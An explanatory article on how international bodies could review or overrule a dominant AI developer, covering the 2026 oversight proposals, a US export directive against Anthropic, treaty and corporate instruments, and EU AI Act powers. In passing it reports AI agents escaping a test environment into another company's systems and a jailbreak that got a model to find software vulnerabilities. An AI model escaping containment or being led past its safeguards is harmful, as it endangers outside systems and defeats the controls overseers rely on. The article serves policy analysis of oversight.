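# Reserved review powers of international bodies over a dominant AI developer

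## Reserved review powers and where they stand for AI

A reserved power is authority over specified decisions that a body keeps for itself when it leaves everything else to an operator. Company boards hold such powers over managers, and states have occasionally written them into the charters of international organisations. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether an international body could hold and use them over a company whose systems every country had come to depend on, while the company kept running those systems. No international body has a worldwide power of this kind today. In the autumn of 2026, however, governments and scientists published several proposals for international oversight of AI, which give a fair idea of how much oversight anyone is yet ready to ask for.

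The owner of an apartment building might hire a manager who finds the tenants, pays the cleaners and calls the lift engineer without asking anyone. The manager has day-to-day control, which for an AI company means running the staff, machines and models and taking every decision not reserved to someone else. But under the contract, the manager needs the owner's approval to sell the building. A review is the examination of a decision, with or without the power to change it, as when the owner goes through the terms of an offer. A reversal is an order that undoes a decision after someone has taken it or carried it out, as when the manager has already sold the building and the owner gets the sale cancelled.

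Suppose the manager ignores the order and keeps the keys. The owner needs a court and, ultimately, police who can enter the building. An owner who lives abroad needs the courts and police of the country where the building stands. An international body has no police of its own, so it would likewise depend on an AI company's host state, the state whose law and police reach the company's offices, staff and data centres. Most developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have the United States or China as their host state, as Biometric Update notes in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). In June 2026, the United States used its power as host state to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its Claude models.

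### From being informed to replacing the operator

Oversight comes in very different strengths, and the word "oversight" hides the differences.

| Power | The owner of the building | An international body and an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | receives the accounts each month | receives test results and incident reports |
| To recommend | advises against a tenant | publishes a standard, or advises the company to delay a release |
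| To block beforehand | must approve a sale before it goes through | must approve a release before it goes ahead |
| To reverse afterwards | can cancel a lease that the manager has signed | can order the company to withdraw a model already in use |
| To replace the operator | can dismiss the manager | can hand the models and data centres to someone else |

The big step is from recommending to blocking, because only then does the company lose the final say. Blocking and reversing differ mainly in what happens when the body does nothing. A release that needs approval has to wait for the body to act, while one that the body can only reverse stays in effect until it does. A body may hold either power without the other. Some decisions cannot be reversed. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it, so once they have left a company's control, an order cannot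 recover them. Replacing the operator is a different kind of power, because the company then no longer runs the system.

Proposals for new AI institutions rarely specify how much power the institution would have. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals by function into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and sharing benefits. Most of these functions require only the power to inform and recommend, though enforcement clearly requires more and emergency response might.

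The United Nations (UN) already has a body at the weak end of the scale, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes an annual report summarizing existing research. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members for a term that began in February 2026, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay and the United States voted against. The US representative called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Since the main host state objects to a panel that writes reports, it is unlikely to welcome a body that could overrule one of its companies.

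### No developer is dominant now

A dominant developer is an AI company so far ahead that others cannot replace its systems quickly enough. Even a large company is not dominant if a country's banks and hospitals that rely on it could move to an equally good rival within a few weeks and manage in the meantime.

By that standard, no developer dominates today. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines many test results into a single score. The median leader kept first place for about seven weeks. This is good evidence that rivals are close behind on test results, but the index would not show whether a company had cornered the supply of chips or tied its customers in so tightly that they could not leave. It also cannot rank models that companies keep to themselves.

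Dominance could still come about in several ways. Governments might pool money, chips and researchers in a joint project that built better systems than any private company could, but the founding states could then at least write powers of review into the project's charter. If computing power became concentrated, a compute provider, meaning a company that supplies the chips or data centres on which developers train and run their models, could decide who was able to compete, even if it built no leading model itself. And if AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research, the company with the best systems will improve them fastest, and a lead of weeks could grow into one that rivals cannot close. One reason to settle powers of review early is that such a lead might well open up faster than states can negotiate a treaty. Another is that a company has less to lose by accepting these powers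 when it does not yet know whether it will win.

Political leaders have complained about a few companies rather than one. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, French President Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", and that Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva also spoke of a handful of technology companies.

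### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

A series of security incidents directly prompted that autumn's proposals. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published. Its 22 signatories at launch were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission.

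The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

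The statement proposes less than its title suggests. The "control" in the title is human control over AI, and the signatories claim none of it for the proposed institution. Without enforcement power, the institution's standards would be recommendations, and its verification would only supply information. A meeting of states could lead to any outcome, but the states would decide it. The demand for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" comes closest to a blocking power, but the signatories do not name anyone who could hold back a model that failed. They do not mention withdrawing a model already in use. The Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), rightly pointed out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no global testing regime.

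Stubb would like something firmer. DCNews reports in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* that he told Politico he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He added that the options should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it came under the UN.

Three weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about containment, which means keeping a model under test from reaching outside systems. According to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, they want an international body that would standardise containment practices and keep a record of failures, and companies would have to report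 every security incident involving a containment failure. The scientists also want frontier models kept off external networks at first and under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, and they consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient. On the scale of powers, the body would receive information and set standards. If states made the standards binding, it could constrain how companies test their models, but neither account gives it the power to undo a company's decision.

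The scientists also partly concede a weakness in their case for a new institution. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and they accept that better sandboxes (sealed test environments) could have prevented those incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, common containment standards would still be useful, but the incidents would do little to justify a power to overrule companies on anything else.

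The Paris Declaration of 9 November differs from both texts in that companies signed it alongside governments. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists as signatories the leaders of nine states and the chief executives of nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The developers also promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control".

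This promise comes closer to a reversal than anything else in the three texts, because a shutdown can take a model out of use after its release. But the company builds the switch and decides when to use it. The promise still matters for any later body with real powers, since that body could not order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. The signatories go no further on international arrangements than seeing value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with the sharing of incident reports. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, as voluntary standards had failed before.

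Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a more ambitious idea, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models, Riehl reports. A board with authority over releases could presumably block them. Canada signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, neither of which includes such a board. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states agree to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while people keep using current, safe applications. That would be far stricter than anything governments have put forward. It would also be a general prohibition, whereas a reserved power lets a body judge one decision at a time.

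### Who did not sign

As of 22 September, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India, Italy and Poland had not signed the Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In Paris, the leaders of the United Kingdom, France and Japan did sign, along with those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The United States, China and India again did not, and Germany, which had backed the Call, was also absent.

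Of the six American companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the declaration in Paris. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, did not. No Chinese company signed the declaration either.

The American refusal was deliberate. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new structures of global governance the next day, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. China's representative argued for limits and close cooperation, but China signed neither text. According to the same account, the governments that pressed hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier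 AI and do not host the companies that build it. So the states that would gain most from a power of review are largely states whose police could not enforce it. American companies, including Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in Paris, which shows that a company may consent when its host state does not. An international body would probably need the consent of both.

### What followed, up to December 2026

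By 22 October, support for the Call had grown to 30 countries and the European Commission, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). On 28 October, Støre and Stubb held an online meeting where leaders and ministers discussed common standards, the oversight of frontier models and cooperation with the UN. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, suggested opening the existing international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country, setting voluntary guidelines for critical areas, and mutually recognising safety evaluations. All of this falls under informing and recommending. The Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reported in *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* that 31 countries took part in the meeting and that experts from the interested states would next discuss possible international mechanisms.

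The division is sharper at the UN itself. On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian site CNews reports 42. The United States and the European Union objected. Russia proposed the text, and CNews reports in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) that its drafters stress the need to keep AI from becoming the monopoly of a few companies and states. That is the closest any of these documents comes to the problem of a dominant developer, but neither report mentions a body that would act against such a monopoly. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

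The Assembly also scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027. Representatives from 170 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that European Union leaders planned to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, and that the EU's technology commissioner considers its AI Act sufficient against rogue systems.

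Singapore made the proposal with the most room for real powers. On 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and pointed to the IAEA as an example for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. Biometric Update reports that it is still unsettled whether a body under such a convention would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

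## Where the legal power to overrule a company comes from

A convention of the kind Singapore wants would bind the states that joined it but not OpenAI or Anthropic, because companies do not sign treaties. In many countries, including the United States, courts will not enforce an international body's order against anyone in the country unless domestic law requires them to.

The leading American case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had ruled that 51 Mexican prisoners in the US had a right to a review of their convictions because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. The US government accepted that the ruling bound the country, but the Supreme Court held that it was not domestic law and that Texas courts did not have to follow it. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, in August 2008. An AI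 review body's ruling could likewise be binding under international law but unenforceable in domestic courts, which would leave the company free to ignore it.

So the body needs a second instrument, one that reaches the company itself. There are five main candidates.

| Instrument | Who may give the order | Which court enforces it | Who can revoke the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state law that carries out a treaty | A ministry or regulator of the host state, acting on the body's decision | The host state's courts | The host state's legislature, and sometimes its executive |
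| Services contract | The international body, within the terms of the contract | The arbitrators or courts that the contract names | Both parties together, or one of them if the contract allows it |
| Special share or charter right | Whoever holds the share or right | The courts of the place where the company is incorporated | Usually the holder, by consenting to a change; the legislature, by changing company law |
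| Ordinary shares | A majority of shareholders, mostly through the directors they elect | The same courts | The holder, by selling; the host state, by restricting foreign ownership |
| The company's own undertaking | Nobody outside the company | Usually none | The company |

European Union law can bind companies directly, though only for what they do in the EU's market.

### Host-state law

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can apply to a private company through the law of the country where the company operates. The convention provides for international inspectors to visit private chemical plants. In the United States, a 1998 act of Congress governs these visits, and if the owner refuses to let the inspectors in, the government can ask an American judge for a warrant. The same act allows the President to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

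An AI treaty could work the same way. Congress might pass an act instructing the Commerce Department to order a developer to withdraw a model whenever the international body decided it should. A company that refused would face fines and ultimately police enforcement, which no other instrument offers. But if a later Congress repealed the act, the company would be free to ignore the body, even though the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

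### The directive of 12 June 2026

The order that the United States gave Anthropic in June 2026 is the best example so far of what a host state can do to a frontier developer, though it was not based on a treaty.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An official told the news site Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

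On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to supply either model to any place outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees. It would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

The order did not mention American users, but they lost the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. A company can carry out a partial reversal only if its systems can tell the affected users from the rest. If they cannot, the reversal will affect far more people than the body ordering it intended.

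Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As far as it could tell, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all frontier developers. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical facts to support the decision.

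The government saw the jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. It reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. Still, the tests are specific enough for others to check, whereas the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons when it gave the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

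The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often sent such letters to chip firms about sales to China. This one cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

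A more basic doubt was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually gives away the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is sceptical, because the department had also said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He also mentions that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members did not think the existing law covered it.

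*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By the company's count, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

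Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside the government's testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. So a short and legally doubtful order left the host state with something close to a standing review before release. The promises are voluntary, but the company made them to a government that had just switched off its best models. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale.

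### Could anyone outside the United States contest it?

Even Americans had difficulty challenging the order. People who object to a US agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the act's provisions on court review, according to the statute in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Challengers could still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal software, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether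 access to a model is an export.

Foreign governments tried to negotiate access instead. The British government wanted an exemption but heard there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic days earlier, but the EU now had to discuss it with the White House. At the G7 summit in Evian, Macron talked with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about getting access to the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should not rely so heavily on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions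 on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

In principle, a government could have complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States was breaking its commitments on trade in services. The United States would have relied on the exception for essential security interests. Such a case usually takes more than a year, which is too long to help a hospital or ministry that has just lost a system. A losing state can also block the outcome by appealing to the organisation's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019.

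The directive also shows that a review body may need to correct dangerous decisions by the host state, and not only those by the company, as is usually assumed. In June the host state made the decision that cut off the rest of the world. If an international body had ordered Anthropic to keep Fable running, the company would have had to choose between defying that order and facing American penalties, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the Americans. A reserved power over access is therefore worth little unless the host state has agreed to have its own orders reviewed too.

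### A compute provider and the International Criminal Court

A host state can also put pressure on an international body through the companies that supply it. The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In February 2025 the United States, which is not a member, imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies then risked penalties for providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

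Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. It is still disputed who decided to disconnect him. The court seems to have taken the risk seriously, because by that autumn it was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

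Over 120 states belong to the court, but they could do little about an American sanction that worked through an American supplier. A body that reviewed AI companies would be equally vulnerable if it kept its email and case files with a firm it supervised, or with any other firm in the same host state. A developer faces a greater danger, because a host state could stop its models by ordering its compute provider to cut it off, whatever the developer or the international body wants.

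### Contracts and special shares after satellite privatisation

Governments have used contracts to oversee companies before. Around 2000, they turned two intergovernmental satellite operators into private companies and left a small international organisation to supervise each one. *The Protection of the Public Interest in the Light of the Commercialisation* (Lyall, 2004) describes these bodies as a way to reassure people that the companies would continue to respect the public interest.

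Inmarsat provided satellite communications to ships. Its member governments agreed in 1998 to privatise it from April 1999, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization (Inmarsat), As Amended*. They kept the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) to make sure that the new company met its public duties. The most important of these was its part in the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which ships in distress use to call for help. The arrangement was close to current proposals for AI, because a private company ran a service on which lives depended while an international body oversaw a few duties and left the rest to the company.

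Inmarsat took on its duties in a public services agreement. According to the table of contents in IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (2024), it had to provide the distress service, avoid discrimination, act for peaceful purposes, try to serve every area that needed mobile satellite communications, and compete fairly. IMSO's *Reference Public Service Agreement* (2026), the current model for such contracts, requires a provider to keep the recognised service running without interruption. The convention, in the consolidated text from IMSO (2024), requires the organisation to sign an agreement with each provider, oversee the service, report on it and make recommendations. So IMSO can hold a provider to its commitments under the agreement, but it does not direct the network.

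IMSO also received a special share in Inmarsat. A special share gives its holder a veto over particular changes, however few shares the holder owns. IMSO's share protected the parts of the company's constitution that dealt with its public duties. Without it, the shareholders could have voted to remove those duties, and IMSO would have had to rely on the contract alone.

There is no well-known case of IMSO taking Inmarsat to arbitration or using its veto. The arrangement may still have worked. Ships were Inmarsat's core customers, so a reliable distress service was good for business, and the company had little reason to defy IMSO. For the same reason, we can learn little from the record about what would happen if a duty cost the company a great deal of money.

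The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, held the strongest sanction. It decides which satellite services count towards a ship's legal duty to carry distress equipment, and a provider that lost this recognition would lose customers. Until 2018, though, Inmarsat was the only satellite operator the agency had recognised, so withdrawing recognition would have deprived ships of the service that the rules were meant to protect. The threat became credible only when the agency recognised a competitor, Iridium. A body that supervises a dominant AI developer would have the same difficulty, since it could hardly punish the company by banning a system that nobody can replace.

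The contract survived several changes in Inmarsat's ownership, including its sale to the American company Viasat in 2023. According to IMSO's *Public Service Agreement with Inmarsat* (2026), the parties ended the contract by mutual agreement on 9 September 2025 and signed a new one the same day, which brought Inmarsat's duties into line with the revised model agreement. The new contract also preserves the organisation's "legacy", and the company takes on the agreement's financial obligations. This was a good way to change a contract, but it required the agreement of the supervised company.

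Intelsat, an intergovernmental operator until 2001, carried telephone and television traffic between continents. After Intelsat was privatised, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) remained to supervise a public services agreement. The agreement required the company to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, continue serving the poorer countries that depended on its satellites, and give access without discrimination. ITSO could monitor this and start a dispute if the company fell short, but it had no say in the rest of Intelsat's business.

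Investors bought and resold Intelsat and loaded it with debt. ITSO soon worried that a bankruptcy or sale could pass the satellites and licences to someone who had never signed the agreement, so it turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licensed many of the satellites. In 2008 the FCC added conditions to Intelsat's licences. Intelsat had to remain a party to the agreement, and nobody could count as its successor under those licences without taking on the same obligations.

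This is the clearest example of ITSO enforcing anything, and it did so by asking the host state for help. A threat to the licence backed the duties set out in the contract. The conditions had anticipated a sale like the one completed in July 2025, when SES, an operator from Luxembourg, bought Intelsat. Under them, SES can be Intelsat's successor only if it takes over the public service obligations. If SES neglected those obligations, ITSO could complain and go to arbitration, but only the FCC could threaten the licences.

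### Why a company would sign

Inmarsat and Intelsat accepted supervision because governments owned them before they became private companies. The governments could make accepting supervision a condition of handing over the satellites, and the new companies had no previous independence to protect. No government owns Anthropic or OpenAI, so a review body would have to offer them something in exchange for their agreement. States could offer public contracts, subsidised computing power or access to their markets. Only the founders of a joint project would be in much the same position as Inmarsat's owners in 1998.

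A special share can reserve much stronger powers than IMSO's did. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share" that lets it block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or production out of the country. That September, U.S. Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use its rights, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. The reserved power changed a business decision within weeks, without the government having to run the steelworks. But the holder was the host state, which had many other ways to put pressure on the company, whereas an international body with the same share would have had to go to court to enforce its rights.

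At least one AI company's charter already grants a right of this general sort. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that entitles it to elect a majority of the board. An international body could in theory hold similar stock, and the courts of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, would enforce its rights. But a large enough majority of the other stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and could end the right that way. A body that wanted a lasting power would need a charter that no majority could amend without its consent, and investors would be reluctant to buy shares on those terms.

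### Buying a say

Buying ordinary shares would be simpler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a proposal on this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bostrom would let private companies develop it, encourage them to accept shareholders worldwide, improve their corporate governance and protect investors against expropriation. The host government would regulate the companies, and states could add international agreements where feasible.

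Bostrom compares this model with government projects like the Manhattan Project, with an international laboratory like CERN, and with Intelsat when it was an intergovernmental organization. He considers his own model very imperfect. Its main attraction is that it uses existing companies, stock exchanges and courts, so it could work even if AGI came soon. It also gives foreign investors a share of the profits, so they have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

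This seems to me a serious proposal for sharing wealth, but it is a weak way to overrule a company. Shareholders vote on directors and a few major matters, and the board decides almost everything else, so shareholders usually cannot order the withdrawal of a model. Influence is also expensive. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, according to Bove, so 1% of it would have cost nearly $10 billion, and half of it more than $480 billion. Even half would not by itself have bought control of the board, because the trust has the right to choose most of the directors. Countries that could not afford a stake would have no say, however much they depended on the models.

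The host state can also restrict foreign shareholding. In the United States, a government committee reviews foreign investment for risks to national security, and the President can block a purchase or force the buyer to sell. Under the June directive, even foreign shareholders in Anthropic, however many there were, had no more right to use Fable on 13 June than anyone else abroad. Bostrom allows for international agreements in addition to shareholding, and a power of review would have to come from those agreements.

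### Undertakings

A company can also promise to accept review. The six American companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, committing themselves to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so neither the US government nor a foreign state could sue to make a company reinstate an auditor it had dismissed.

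Some companies have set up panels and promised to follow their rulings, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. Such promises have some force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a public promise that the company never meant to keep might count as deception. Investors could complain of a misleading statement, and an auditor who resigned in protest would attract attention. But every legal route depends on the host state, and the company can usually avoid them all by announcing that it has changed its policy.

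Anthropic's June promises and the September accord are equally voluntary, but a company would probably be more reluctant to break the June promises. The government had just shown what it could do, and those promises addressed what had provoked it. An international body that relied on voluntary commitments would need a comparable threat behind them, and at present it has none.

### Should a company answer to foreign states at all?

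Many people would reject all five instruments on principle. An American company obeys laws made by a government that Americans elect and can remove, but a board of foreign states would not answer to those voters. Some of its members would be dictatorships, and others might be rivals of the United States that would use a safety review to slow down a competitor. If the board could overrule a release that the elected government had approved, the citizens of the host state would lose a decision that belonged to them.

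The reply is that the people affected abroad have no vote. Users in Canada and Ohio lost Fable at the same time on 12 June, but only those in Ohio can vote for the next president. This reply rests on what political philosophers call the principle of affected interests, which holds that whoever is affected by a decision should have a say in it. But almost any decision affects somebody abroad. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, debtors in Brazil suffer, but hardly anyone concludes that Brazilians should vote on those rates.

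A dominant developer could differ from others in leaving people abroad with no alternative. In June they still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so for most purposes the loss was an inconvenience. The directive is therefore a weaker case for foreign review than some European politicians suggested. The argument would be much stronger against a developer that really was dominant. Even then, it would support a say only in decisions that could cut off or endanger users abroad, not in the company's prices or its choice of research.

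The objection also assumes that the elected government is under control at home. In June an official sent a confidential letter under a statute that Congress had largely shielded from ordinary court review, and American users had no more warning than foreign ones. Outside review might have protected Americans too. An elected government can also agree to be overruled, as many have done by accepting the judgments of human rights courts. If Congress passed a law giving effect to an international body's decisions, American voters would have consented through their representatives. They could withdraw that consent at the next election, which would leave the company subject only to the US government.

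## Market access: the European Union's powers over AI and cloud providers

A company that sells abroad has to follow the law of the countries it sells in, even if its host state never consents to outside review. The European Union (EU) makes such law for 27 countries. It is the only supranational body that can give foreign AI developers binding orders under a law written for AI.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

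The Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models because these models might cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"), for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. These providers must assess and reduce the risks. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

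### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows it to require a company to hand over the documents the Act obliges the company to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

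If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* (European Commission). It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), a company may have to give the examiners its model weights, the infrastructure the model runs on, and every level of access its employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the examiners' work. This is sensible because a company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them.

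The Commission's strongest powers are in *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition. It may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Under *Article 101*, in the same edition, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

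A withdrawal reverses a release that the company has already made. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so a new model goes on sale unless the Commission acts. The July regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the rules. This comes close to a power to block, but a court may strike it down. A company could argue that the legislators did not give the Commission this power, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures, and none of Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 mentions interim measures.

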